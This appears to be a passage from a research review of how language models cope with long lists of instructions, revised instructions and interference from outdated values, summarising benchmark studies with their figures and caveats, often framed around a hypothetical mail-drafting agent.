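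According to Arize, losses begin at 200 to 300 words for the 2025 models and "closer to 2,000" for the 2026 models. Several of the new failures have little to do with keeping track of instructions. A safety filter blocked Claude's answers when the list contained combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Arize removed words that a moderation tool flagged and still had to retry often, so Claude's results cover only the attempts that weren't blocked. Gemini sometimes used its whole output allowance on hidden reasoning. GPT-5.5 sometimes replied that a coherent report with 4,000 exact terms would not fit within practical response limits.

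The rerun is a vendor's test that has not been peer reviewed, though Arize plans a formal paper. It used only 56 calls to DeepSeek V4 Pro and 92 to GPT-5.5, including trial runs. Its figures are still good evidence that the 2025 ceiling no longer applies to keyword lists. Arize also concludes that developers can now put very long lists of instructions into a single file, but it acknowledges that including keywords is only a proxy for following the instructions in such files.

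Instructions to include keywords are easier to follow than many others because each one is finished once the word appears. A model can take the words in any order, write a sentence that uses a few of them and move on. But it has to keep following an instruction such as a ban on deleting mail for the whole task.

### Up to 160 rules for one essay

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) used rules that are harder to satisfy together. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, and each model wrote 160 essays at each number of rules. Five rules were always the same: a word-count range, a required first word, a required closing sentence, a fixed number of paragraphs and no exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule. The table shows joint compliance.

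| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.919 | 0.825 | 0.312 | 0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.938 | 0.750 | 0.238 | 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.850 | 0.594 | 0.119 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 35B | 0.725 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 27B | 0.588 | 0.350 | 0.094 | 0.006 |

With 80 rules, three of Gemini's 160 essays and one of Qwen 27B's satisfied every rule. With 120 and 160 rules, no essay from any model satisfied them all.

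This is a steeper fall than p<sup>n</sup> predicts. If Claude Sonnet 5 had kept the per-rule reliability it showed at ten rules, its joint compliance would have been 0.88 at 20 rules, 0.77 at 40 and 0.60 at 80. Those predictions should themselves be too low, because Eliav considers the five fixed rules harder, and they make up half the list at ten rules but only a sixteenth at 80.

Eliav gives more direct evidence in a footnote, reporting without figures that joint compliance with the five fixed rules alone also reaches the floor by the time the prompt has 80 rules. There are always five fixed rules, so more chances to fail can't explain this. The other 75 rules must make at least one of the five much harder to follow. The word-count range is an obvious candidate, since the essay has to fit in every required word. That would again be a conflict within the task more than a limit on what the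 model can keep track of.

Eliav also varied how the rules appeared in the prompt. Joint compliance reached its floor whether the rules were in markdown, plain text, prose or a table. Markdown did not reliably produce a higher compliance rate than plain text. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message had a larger effect, but its direction depended on the model. At 160 rules, the move raised the compliance rate by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

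Gemini also failed in a way the other models did not. When given 40 or more rules in prose or a table, it often wrote no essay and returned only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules. At 80 rules, its compliance rate was 11 points lower with prose than with plain text, and 15 points lower with a table. Like Gemini 3.1 Pro's missing reports in Arize's test, these answers break nearly every rule at once, so we can learn little from them about how many rules the model could have followed.

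### Reducing an instruction to a word swap

Kutomanov designed a test that avoids such conflicts. The model receives a meaningless string of common nouns and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", and must copy the text, replacing every "lake" with "stone". No rule produces a word that another rule replaces, so following one never makes another harder to satisfy. Each occurrence of a word that has a rule counts as one trial, and a program compares the answer with the only correct text. A short published example has 20 words, two rules and ten trials.

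Kutomanov ran 2,958 such requests on GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, with up to 256 rules and texts of up to 10,240 words. That came to 642,430 trials. A statistical model then separated the effect of the number of rules from the effects of text length, the position of a word in the answer, the position of a rule in the list, and density, which is the share of distinct words in the text that have a rule. It works with the logarithm of the odds of a correct replacement:

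$$\eta=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here π is the probability of a correct replacement. Each doubling of the number of rules lowered η by about 0.43 (95% interval ±0.10), which multiplies the odds of a correct replacement by about 0.65. If a model makes 99.9% of replacements correctly with one rule, it would make about 99.1% correctly with 32 rules, which is five doublings. Accuracy fell gradually as rules were added, with no sudden drop, and was slightly lower for rules far down the list.

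Kutomanov defines instruction capacity as the number of rules at which the share of correct replacements falls to a chosen level, with the other loads at their lightest. At a level of 0.95, GPT-4o mini's capacity was 37 to 38 rules, but only 18 to 19 when every word in the text had a rule. Because this share falls smoothly as rules are added, a stricter level would give a smaller capacity for the same model.

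The capacity is also a poor guide to performance on heavier tasks. With eight rules and a text containing only eight distinct words, GPT-4o mini made about half of the replacements correctly. With eight rules and 64 distinct words, it made nearly all of them correctly, although that text was longer. In the fitted model, going from rare replacements to a rule for every word lowers predicted performance by about 9.4 on the η scale, more than twenty times the effect of doubling the number of rules. The work required at each step seems to matter more here than the number of rules.

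In about a third of the requests (995 of 2,958), GPT-4o mini lost its place in the text, and line after line no longer matched. All nine requests with 256 rules failed this way. But once Kutomanov accounted for text length and density, the number of rules had no effect on this kind of failure. Each doubling of the text length multiplied the odds of it by about 11. Without this adjustment, the nine failures would have suggested a limit somewhere below 256 rules.

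Removing meaning from the task also makes it less realistic. Nobody gives an agent 38 arbitrary noun swaps, and none of the test's rules require judgement, such as deciding whether an email is urgent. The test measures one ability cleanly, but the results come from a single old, small model.

### Why 2,000, 80 and 38 can all be right

The three figures answer different questions.

| Study | What each rule requires | What the figure marks | Models |
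|---|---|---|---|
| Arize | One word, anywhere in a report | About 2,000 rules before the compliance rate starts to fall | Four frontier models, spring 2026 |
| Eliav | A feature of an essay, or a word to use or avoid | Joint compliance near zero by 80 rules | Claude Sonnet 5 and four others, 2026 |
| Kutomanov | A word swap at every occurrence | 95% of replacements correct at 37 to 38 rules | GPT-4o mini, 2024 |

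Differences in scoring alone account for much of the gap between these results. A model that follows each of 38 rules 95% of the time is exactly at Kutomanov's level, but by the p<sup>n</sup> formula it follows all 38 in only 14% of answers. With 80 rules at the same reliability, that falls to 2%, close to Eliav's floor. GPT-5.5 scores 99% at 5,000 keywords on Arize's measure, but it leaves out about 50 keywords per report, so its joint compliance would also be zero. Eliav's data show the same effect within a single model. Claude Haiku 4.5's joint compliance was already zero at 80 rules, but its curve for individual rules didn't bend until about 98.

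But scoring can't explain all of the difference. The spring 2026 models in Arize's test included all 500 keywords, so they would presumably include all 80 in a shorter list nearly every time. With 80 of Eliav's rules, none of Claude Sonnet 5's 160 essays followed every rule. Either Eliav's rules are much harder to satisfy together, or the models differ greatly, or both. No model appears in more than one of the three studies, so the results don't show how much each factor contributes. Testing Claude Sonnet 5 on 80 keywords alone, then adding the word-count range and the banned words one at a time, would do much to answer this.

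The difference in tasks probably matters most for an agent. A required keyword is like a request to mention an invoice number, which the model can deal with once. The mail assistant's ban on deleting is more like a banned word, because it applies until the run ends. The assistant's rule about replying in the sender's language is like Kutomanov's swaps, because the incoming text determines when the rule applies and what it requires. Arize's figure of 2,000 is therefore a poor guide to how many standing instructions an operator can safely add.

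The assistant has twenty-three instructions, close to the 20 rules in Eliav's second step, where the five models followed every rule in 35% to 83% of essays. At Claude Sonnet 5's rate of 75%, ten out of forty drafts would contain at least one lapse, although fewer than twenty-three instructions would apply to most drafts. Rules from real agents may be even harder to follow. Kutomanov describes AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark whose prompts come from working agent applications and contain about 12 constraints each. The best model tested followed every constraint in fewer than 30% of the prompts. By the p<sup>n</sup> formula, that is a reliability of at most about 0.90 per constraint. Models had the most trouble with constraints that depended on one another and with following the descriptions of their tools.

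## Which instructions are dropped first?

In tests, some kinds of instruction fail far more often than others, and an instruction's position in the prompt can also affect how often it fails. The mail assistant's twenty-three instructions are therefore probably not equally likely to fail.

### Where the instruction stands

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), which Kutomanov summarises, reported the best-known position effect. Liu and colleagues asked models questions whose answers were in one item of a long input. Accuracy was highest when that item was at the very beginning or end and dropped noticeably when it was in the middle, even for models built for long contexts.

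Following a rule throughout a task is different from finding a fact once, and newer models may also behave differently. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether a rule's position affects compliance in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads a file of project rules at the start of each session. The rule was to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". McMillan placed it at one of five positions in a 250-line file, from top to bottom, and ran 50 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for each position. Position had no detectable effect, although the design had a 99% chance of detecting a shift of ten percentage points. A smaller effect remains possible, since the Bayesian analysis didn't positively support "no effect". The coding task mattered more, with compliance differing by 26.2 points between two tasks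 that had similar numbers of functions.

A 250-line file is probably only a few thousand tokens, so we can't infer from this result what happens to a rule with 30,000 tokens of email on either side. The result does suggest that reordering rules within an ordinary configuration file isn't worth much effort with a model like Sonnet 4.6.

Order within a list has had clearer effects, but the direction has varied between models. Kutomanov describes an older experiment in which researchers shuffled a list of 3 to 20 words and had models write a text that included all of them. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 included the early words more often, while the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did better on the late ones. With the much longer keyword lists that Jaroslawicz and colleagues used, models mostly did better on early words.

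### Hard constraints before easy ones

Perhaps the order matters because of what comes first, not just how early it comes. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested this with 200 writing tasks, each with ten different sets of seven constraints. They ranked the constraints by how often models failed them, then arranged each set in 12 ways, which made 24,000 prompts. An index describes each arrangement by comparing all pairs of constraints in it:

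$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{pairs with the harder first}-\text{pairs with the easier first}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The measure of constraint order is 1 when the constraints run from hardest to easiest and −1 when they run from easiest to hardest. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3. The model received either everything in a single message or the task first and then the constraints one after another. In the second condition, a program scored only the final answer.

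Most models did better when the hard constraints came first. The table shows the percentage of each kind of constraint that Llama 3 8B followed, from hardest to easiest in the paper's ranking.

| Kind of constraint | One message, easy first | One message, hard first | Several messages, easy first | Several messages, hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 27.5 | 30.0 | 62.6 | 44.1 |
| Language of the answer | 28.2 | 67.1 | 64.0 | 70.9 |
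| No commas | 23.3 | 53.1 | 54.2 | 69.6 |
| Format | 71.1 | 78.0 | 21.6 | 81.4 |
| Keywords | 68.6 | 77.2 | 57.8 | 85.1 |
| Upper or lower case | 49.6 | 59.2 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Closing phrase or quotation marks | 62.9 | 57.4 | 10.8 | 72.6 |
| Postscript or placeholders | 81.2 | 74.6 | 16.6 | 87.2 |
| All kinds together | 53.3 | 61.0 | 44.5 | 70.7 |

The paper's percentages imply that, in a single message, the language rule and the ban on commas produced nearly two thirds of the net gain from putting hard constraints first, although they made up only a seventh of the constraints. Length, the hardest kind, barely improved, and the two easiest kinds got worse when they moved to the end. The results therefore don't show whether hard constraints benefit from going first because they are hard, or whether a few particular kinds benefit from it.

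Putting hard constraints first gains more overall when the instructions are spread over several messages, but the cause seems to be different. Moving postscripts and placeholders from the start to the end lost 7 points in a single message but gained 71 points over several, probably because the model rewrites its answer after each message and drops a postscript it added earlier. Length constraints also did better when they came last, which fits this explanation. Over several messages, the latest request has the advantage, and "hard first" works better mainly because it puts the easy constraints, which rewriting tends to destroy, last.

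Zeng and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how strongly each constraint influenced Llama 3 8B's answers. Each kind of constraint had the most influence when hard constraints came first, except the two easy kinds that also lost accuracy in that order. This matches the accuracy scores but doesn't establish a cause. With hard constraints first in a single message, the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that satisfied all seven constraints rose only from 1.95% to 3.5%.

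### Counts, conditions and tools

Zeng and colleagues ranked length as the hardest kind of constraint, and exact counts were also among the instructions that models had trouble with in Harada and colleagues' tests. Unlike a keyword request, a word limit depends on the whole answer, including the part the model has yet to write. Harada and colleagues' tests probably understate the differences between kinds of instruction, because they left out instructions that models rarely followed even alone, such as starting a certain paragraph with a given word.

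Constraints that come due at the end of an answer are also fragile. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) combined formatting rules with a second task, and compliance with end-of-answer rules suffered most. Kutomanov gives the loss as up to 50%, while prohibitions hardly suffered. (Over many turns, Gamage found the opposite weakness, with prohibitions fading first.)

The real agent prompts in AgentIF include kinds of instruction that these tests leave out. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, took the system prompts of 50 agents, among them the coding tool Cursor, and paired them with about 20 user requests each. After filtering, they had 707 prompts with an average of 1,723 words. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest compliance rate of the 15 models, 59.8%. Its results by kind were:

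| How the prompt states the constraint | Followed | What the constraint governs | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through an example | 80.8% | Format | 66.1% |
| Plainly | 59.8% | Meaning and style | 59.1% |
| With a condition ("if …, then …") | 37.5% | Use of tools | 43.2% |

The other models were weak in the same two areas, and none followed more than 42% of conditional constraints or 46% of tool constraints. The conditional figures count only cases in which the condition applied, so a model earned no credit for ignoring a rule that didn't apply.

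Qi and colleagues tested whether models fail conditional constraints because they don't notice that the condition has come true. They took the conditional constraints that four models had failed, deleted the "if" part, and ran the prompts again. If a model now complied, they attributed the original failure to the condition, which accounted for somewhat more than 30% of the failures. In most of the others, the model didn't do what the rule required even when it applied unconditionally. What conditional rules require may be harder to do, or models may tend to fail a constraint again once they have failed it, whatever its wording.

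The most common tool errors were using a forbidden tool and failing to use a required one. Wrong names and wrong parameters were less common. Reasoning models skipped required tools more often than other models did, and the researchers suggest that these models may have relied on their internal knowledge instead.

Failures also cluster in certain prompts. If failures were independent, a compliance rate of 59.8% with 11.9 constraints per prompt would mean that o1-mini got everything right in about 0.2% of cases, but it did so in 26.9%. Some prompts must therefore produce many failures while others produce none, perhaps because one wrong decision about a tool breaks several rules. For an agent drafting emails, that would mean a few drafts with many failures, which are easier for a reviewer to catch than one failure in every draft.

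The newest models tested in AgentIF date from spring 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current frontier models. A later figure comes from AdvancedIF, a different benchmark described by Kutomanov, which has up to 20 expert-written criteria for each dialogue. GPT-5 satisfied every criterion in 77.9% of cases on average. A judge model did the scoring, and the prompts differ, so the gap between 27% and 78% doesn't measure progress. Neither figure shows whether models still do worst on instructions involving conditions and tools.

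### Keeping the rule and breaking the program

A model can also follow an added requirement but fail at the task itself. In *Constraint decay* (Conference on Language Modeling, 2026), Dente, Satriani and Papotti had agents write the server for a publishing service with articles, comments and user profiles. All 80 tasks required the same behaviour and used the same test suite of 291 checks. The tasks were divided equally among eight web frameworks. Besides the framework, a prompt could specify up to three structural requirements: a four-layer architecture, a particular database, and a particular object-relational mapper (ORM, a library that lets a program handle database records as objects).

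The researchers ran two open-source agent programs, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenHands, with several models and three attempts per task. A separate program inspected the code, and a run that broke a structural requirement scored zero. When the tasks had no structural requirements, eight combinations of agent and model passed more than half of the checks. Their scores fell by an average of 30 points when all three structural requirements were added. GPT-5.2 fell from 78.2% to 48.0% on a subset of 16 tasks. The most resilient combination, OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5, still passed 78.6% of the checks, but only 8.3% of its runs passed every check.

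The agents mostly kept the structural requirements, although the name "constraint decay" suggests they dropped them. When the researchers ignored breaches and counted only the behavioural checks, no score changed by more than 2.7 points. Of 194 failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-Next, they attributed 1% to a broken constraint and about 71% to faulty logic, such as a database query that returned the wrong records. The inspection searched the code for patterns, so it could miss some breaches, such as an ORM that the program loaded but never used. However, undetected breaches can't explain why the servers misbehaved.

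To find the cost of each requirement, Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in only that one:

| Added requirement | Average change in checks passed (points) |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL database | −19.3 |
| SQLite database | −14.3 |
| Four-layer architecture | −9.1 |
| SQLAlchemy (ORM for Python) | −1.5 |
| Sequelize (ORM for Node.js) | −0.6 |

An ORM requirement barely lowers performance, and both ORM figures are within their margins of error. If the number of instructions caused the decline, an ORM requirement should lower performance about as much as a database requirement does. The difficulty comes from making a database work, and naming a library for a database that the program already needs adds little to it. The study is therefore good evidence that agents struggle with realistic server code, but much weaker evidence that they lose track of requirements as the list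 grows.

### Do models choose what to drop?

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gave 15 models 444 sets of constraints, each proven impossible for any text to satisfy. Every model dropped the same kinds of constraint. The models favored including something concrete over avoiding something abstract, prohibitions over requirements, and natural prose over an imposed structure. This consistency could be read as a sign that models decide which instructions matter less, as an overloaded person might. The paper suggests that models preserve whichever constraint took more planning.

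But a consistent outcome doesn't require the model to decide which instruction to drop. A model can include a required word by writing it once, whereas nearly any word can break a rule against a common letter. The model would usually follow the first instruction even if nothing in it ranked the two. The same study found that models break a ban on a letter almost immediately or not at all, which looks more like an effect of ordinary vocabulary than a deliberate choice. These sets also test conflicting instructions, not large numbers of compatible ones, where none has to be dropped.

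The coding agents don't appear to have ranked their instructions sensibly either. They kept the folder layout but delivered servers that returned wrong data, and few users would put the layout first. The agents probably just made mistakes in the harder part of the work. A model can openly decline part of a request, as GPT-5.5 did with 4,000 keywords, but most lapses in these studies are unannounced. Difficulty explains these lapses without assuming that the model chose which instructions to drop.

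### Does calling a rule important help?

If models ranked their instructions by importance, telling them which one matters most should change which ones they follow. A clean test would use a long list of compatible rules, mark one as the most important, and move the mark from rule to rule to control for difficulty and position. None of the studies below does this, though several come close.

Stating which instruction takes priority has its clearest effect when two instructions conflict. In *Control Illusion* (2025), explicitly marking the priority constraint raised obedience to it in all six models, by 17 to 43 percentage points when the guidance was in the system prompt. GPT-4o's rate rose from 36.6% to 71.4%. Stated priority can therefore determine which of two incompatible instructions a model follows, but this result doesn't show whether it also keeps a model from overlooking one of twenty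 compatible rules.

Stronger wording can also reduce compliance. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested an operator's constraint that conflicted with a user's request, wording the constraint at three levels of strictness. Mean compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% at the second level, then fell to 85.0% at the strictest. Between the last two levels, DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%, while Qwen 3 235B improved from 70.6% to 82.0%. The stricter versions added content as well as emphasis, because they more explicitly rejected attempts to override the constraint. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that urgent wording, an assigned persona and a required output format could together make some models' code much less reliable, although GPT-4.1 models were resistant to the effect.

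For compatible instructions, the closest evidence on whether emphasis helps comes from *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, in which a reminder restored compliance with a formatting rule to between 90% and 100%. The reminder emphasised the rule, but it also separated the rule from the task and repeated it at the end of the prompt. The study didn't test these changes separately, so repetition alone may explain the improvement.

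High stakes seem to have little effect on compliance when the model has to infer them. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compared agents buying routine supplies with agents buying safety equipment, such as hard hats and fire extinguishers, under the same purchasing rules. The agents were not told that the rules mattered more for safety equipment and had to infer it from the shopping list. Compliance differed by no more than 8 points in almost all comparisons, and in no consistent direction. With only 25 trials per configuration, chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size.

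## Do old instructions and values interfere with new ones?

When a user changes an instruction during a run, the old version usually stays in the context. Suppose the mail assistant's user limits drafts to 150 words, then changes the limit to 100, then 80, and finally 120. The context now contains all four limits, but only the last one applies.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of interference between earlier and later information. In proactive interference, earlier information disrupts the use of later information. For example, an assistant might keep a draft under an earlier limit of 80 words although the limit is now 120. In retroactive interference, later information disrupts the use of earlier information. If the user asks to return to her original limit of 150 words, the assistant might use a later limit of 100 instead. Agents face mostly proactive interference, because the latest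 version of an instruction is normally the one they should follow.

### Up to 400 values for one category

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, measured proactive interference using long lists that repeatedly updated the values of 46 categories, such as visual art, tools and landforms. In a short example, the value for visual art changes from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat to "seascape", with updates to other categories in between. The prompt named the categories before and after the list and asked for the latest value of each. The number of values per category ranged from 3 to 400, so the longest lists had 18,400 entries.

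Each time the number of updates doubled, accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points. Medium-sized and large models both started at 100%. By 400 updates, all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to zero, while the large ones were still fairly accurate.

With few updates, most wrong answers were values that came just before the final one. As updates accumulated, the wrong answers came from earlier in the list. With the most updates, models often gave values that had never appeared in the list, although many wrong answers were still among the category's first few values.

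The updates are shuffled, so the last values of 46 categories are scattered over roughly the final 200 entries, and the model has to search all of them. Wang and Sun's argument that the answers are easy to find because they come near the end is therefore only partly right. The order of the list also changes how models fail. When each category's updates were grouped together instead of shuffled, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a number of updates that depended on the model, then dropped abruptly to almost zero.

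### Separating old values from length

Adding updates also makes the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a test that kept the length the same. Every list had 46 categories with either 125 or 350 values each, and the prompt asked for the last value in each of 1 to 46 categories. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 100% right when asked about two categories and less than 5% when asked about all 46.

Length can't explain this drop because it stayed constant. The number of old values per category did too, so the test doesn't show that old values cause the errors. Only the number of answers grew, but that alone isn't enough to cause failure, since the larger models gave all 46 answers correctly when each category had just three values. The models failed when they had to give many answers and each category had many old values.

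Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, isolated the effect of old values more cleanly. In one of their tests, a long dialogue changes a single detail, such as the identifier of a meeting room or a pickup locker, 256 times and then asks for the current value. The control version replaces the earlier identifiers with neutral text of the same word count. GPT-4o answered all 36 controls correctly but only 3 or 4 of the 36 dialogues that contained old values, depending on the output setting. In nearly all its errors, it gave an old value of the right detail. This is strong evidence that outdated values reduce accuracy by more than the added length alone would.

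Wang and Sun also tested which models resist interference best. They scored 30 open models by the area under each model's accuracy curve, then compared the scores with model size and context window length. Larger models resisted interference better (p = 0.005). A longer window lets an agent keep more old versions, but it did not detectably help models ignore them (p = 0.886). Size and window length together explained only 26% of the variation between models.

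### Telling a model to forget

Telling models which values were out of date helped only a little in Wang and Sun's tests. After most of the old values but before the last ones, they inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to a category. At 100 updates, this improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini less accurate. Errors also clustered around the instruction, because models tended to return values from just before it. Asking models to concentrate on what came next, or announcing that a new session was starting, also helped little.

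Wang and Sun got much better results by inserting an invented exchange: a user's question about the current values, the assistant's answer, and another user message that introduced the remaining updates as a new task. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. But the exchange weakens the influence of everything before it, including instructions that still apply.

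Mentioning an old value can cause errors even when the text labels it as outdated. Guo and colleagues took dialogues in which a user's preferences change and added a sentence stating that an earlier choice was no longer current. They moved this sentence closer to the final question while keeping all the messages the same. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, gave old values in 36.7% of cases when the sentence was close to the question and in 14.8% when it was further away. GPT-4o never gave an old value either way, so this seems to be a weakness of smaller models.

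### First values and last values

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, compared the two kinds of interference in 39 models. They used the same sort of list, with 46 categories and N values per category, for N from 3 to 300. Prompts with identical lists asked for either each category's first value, which tests retroactive interference, or its last value, which tests proactive interference.

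With A(N) as the percentage of correct answers at N, each model's score was

$$\text{score}=\int_{N=3}^{300}A(N)\,d\log_{10}(N+1)$$

A model that made no errors would score about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on last values.

| Model | First values | Last values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 178.3 | 67.9 |
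| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |

The average gap was 69.5 points. Chattaraj and Raj report that this was 1.73 times the standard deviation of the gaps (an effect size of d = 1.73). At N = 300, the models got about 25% of first values right but only 3% of last values.

However, the lists may have made first values easier to find. Each list is described as having 46 initial pairs followed by shuffled updates. If the initial pairs form a single block, a model can answer every question about first values from the first 46 entries, while the last values are scattered near the end. This difference could explain part of the gap. A fairer comparison would also put the last values in a block.

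o1's score on last values looks odd as well. The formula gives 22.0 for a model that gets everything right at N = 3 and nothing right from N = 10 onwards. Interference would normally build up more gradually, so o1 may have failed for another reason, such as returning incomplete answers. In 42.5% of all errors on last values, the models gave no value at all.

This also affects how to interpret the paper's finding that more than 97% of wrong answers carried no sign of uncertainty. By the paper's breakdown, about 45% of all errors were missing values, which a user could notice. Slightly more than half were other values from the right category, which are dangerous because an outdated word limit, for example, looks as plausible as the current one.

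The two studies disagree about whether larger models are better at resisting proactive interference. Wang and Sun found that they are, but Chattaraj and Raj found that model size predicted resistance to retroactive interference (R² = 0.49) and not to proactive interference (R² = 0.06). This is weak evidence against Wang and Sun's finding, because Chattaraj and Raj used estimated parameter counts for commercial models and assigned GPT-5 nano the same 2.5 trillion parameters as GPT-5.

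### Do people show the opposite pattern?

Chattaraj and Raj describe their result as the reverse of the usual human pattern, in which new learning disrupts old memories (retroactive interference) more than old memories disrupt new learning (proactive interference). However, they are more cautious in their summary of the human research, where they say that which kind is stronger depends on the experiment. Retroactive interference tends to be stronger when people learn pairs of items and are tested immediately, but extensive earlier learning can make proactive interference stronger.

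Lists with up to 299 outdated values before the current one involve a lot of earlier learning. Chattaraj and Raj tested no people, so we don't know whether people would show the opposite pattern from models on these lists. The claim that models reverse the pattern seen in human memory is based on different tasks, and testing it would require giving people and models the same lists.

### Why an old value can win

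Guo and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B answered with an old value, the current value was still available in their internal state, but the models didn't use it. They trained a simple classifier to identify the current value from the model's internal state at the point of answering. On these errors, the classifier gave the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama, compared with 3% to 6% for a classifier trained on shuffled labels.

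Attention weights seem to be part of the reason. In Qwen, old values' share of the attention weight on old and current values was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model failed than when it succeeded. To test whether this mattered, the researchers shifted weight from old values to the current one in several small models. In Qwen2.5-3B, this corrected 678 of 711 old-value errors. A simpler version with a fixed shift corrected only 13 of 491 errors in Qwen2.5-14B, so the evidence is much weaker for the larger model.

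Guo and colleagues use a simplified model with one attention layer to explain why more old values do more harm. In this model, the network copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight, so the toy formula for dilution gives the chance of the right answer, with only the k old values as competitors. If the current value scores 4 points above each of them, the results are:

| Old values (k) | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
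|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the current value | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Each doubling lowers accuracy by 14 to 17 percentage points, which is close to the straight-line decline that Wang and Sun measured. Other mechanisms could produce the same pattern, but this calculation shows that it can occur without a special memory store filling up. Many old values can together outweigh the current one, even if each has only a weak effect.

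Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, proposes adding a component that suppresses outdated entries, but has tested it only in a tiny network with 793,000 parameters.

### Reasoning models

Wang and Sun found that models that reasoned before answering did no better than the ordinary versions in three of four comparisons, and the reasoning versions used up their output allowance at about 100 updates or fewer. But those tests ended in May 2025, and newer models do much better on simple updates. When Guo and colleagues changed one detail 256 times, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the current value in all 36 dialogues, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 34. These models might still fail Wang and Sun's tests, which require models to report up to 46 values at once.

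Newer models still fail when each update depends on earlier ones. Guo and colleagues wrote logs in which 2,048 operations move items among 16 slots, then asked models what one slot contained. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although 9 of Opus's 22 failures hit the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final contents.

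The researchers count these failures as update errors, but interference probably doesn't cause all of them. To find the current contents, a model has to follow a long chain of moves, and one mistake can produce a wrong answer even if the model ignores every outdated value. Whatever the cause, an assistant that has moved hundreds of messages between folders should check where a message is now instead of working it out from its own log.

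### From values to instructions

A user might change a word limit three or four times, but an agent's context is more likely to contain hundreds of outdated versions of a fact, such as the number of unread messages, than of a rule. In the list tests, however, the prompt directly requests the current value. The mail assistant has to apply the current word limit without first being asked to state it, so after a few revisions it could do worse than the list tests suggest.

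*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested revised instructions more directly. It took constraints from real conversations, such as being snarky or avoiding pronouns, and used them in simulated 50-turn conversations. In two conditions, a new constraint replaced the old one every five or ten turns. The study covered ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and a judge model checked whether each answer followed the current constraint.

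Each time a new constraint replaced an old one, average compliance returned to its initial level, even late in the conversation. Old constraints therefore did little to stop models from adopting new ones. But compliance then often declined faster than it had at the start of the conversation.

Proactive interference could explain the faster decline, since outdated constraints accumulate. The decline could also come from the longer conversation or from the model's own earlier answers, which are examples of following a different rule. The scores can't separate these explanations because they cover only the current constraint, so they don't show whether a failed answer followed an old one. The researchers also chose constraints at random, and many pairs are compatible. For example, an answer can be snarky and avoid pronouns, so continuing to follow the old rule often wouldn't stop a model from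 following the new one. A better test would replace each constraint with its opposite and score answers against both.

*Lost with a Map* (2026) offers some support for interference. It masked the original mentions of an old and a new value in turn to measure how much each affected the answers of eight models. Right after an update, the new mention had more influence in every model. Four turns later, the old mention had more influence in four models, and the other four showed no detectable difference. If instructions behave like these values, a revision would have its greatest advantage over the old instruction just after the user makes it, which is the pattern in SEQUOR.

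Current reasoning models did well when Guo and colleagues asked them to act on revised constraints. One task was to book a venue, a caterer and a shuttle under requirements for capacity, diet and budget, some of which later messages had changed or withdrawn. Another was to schedule sessions. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining answers were unusable or cut off, and none was a readable decision based on old requirements. The test had only 24 underlying scenarios. Its prompts also explained exactly which requirements took priority, so the results show what these models can do when the rules for revision are clear.

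A model can also adopt a revision but leave traces of the old version. In *AFVE-Bench* (2026), which tests models on revising text, 472 of the 2,388 answers that adopted the new target (about 20%) still revealed the framing they were supposed to drop. For instance, if the user asks the mail assistant to turn a complaint into a friendly enquiry, the new draft might open by saying that it is not a complaint.

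## Can an agent watch for something while doing a demanding task?

The mail assistant has one monitored goal, which is to alert the user when the landlord's email arrives. It may sort mail for two hundred steps before then, and must still send the alert. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for carrying out an intention later while busy with something else. The trigger can be an event, as here, or a time, such as four o'clock.

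There are two main accounts of how people do this. In one, people keep monitoring for the right moment, which takes resources away from the main task. Smith (2003) found evidence of this in people who had to hold an intention while they worked. McDaniel and Einstein (2000) proposed that people sometimes monitor, but that at other times the cue brings the intention to mind without monitoring, as when a postbox reminds someone of the letter in her bag.

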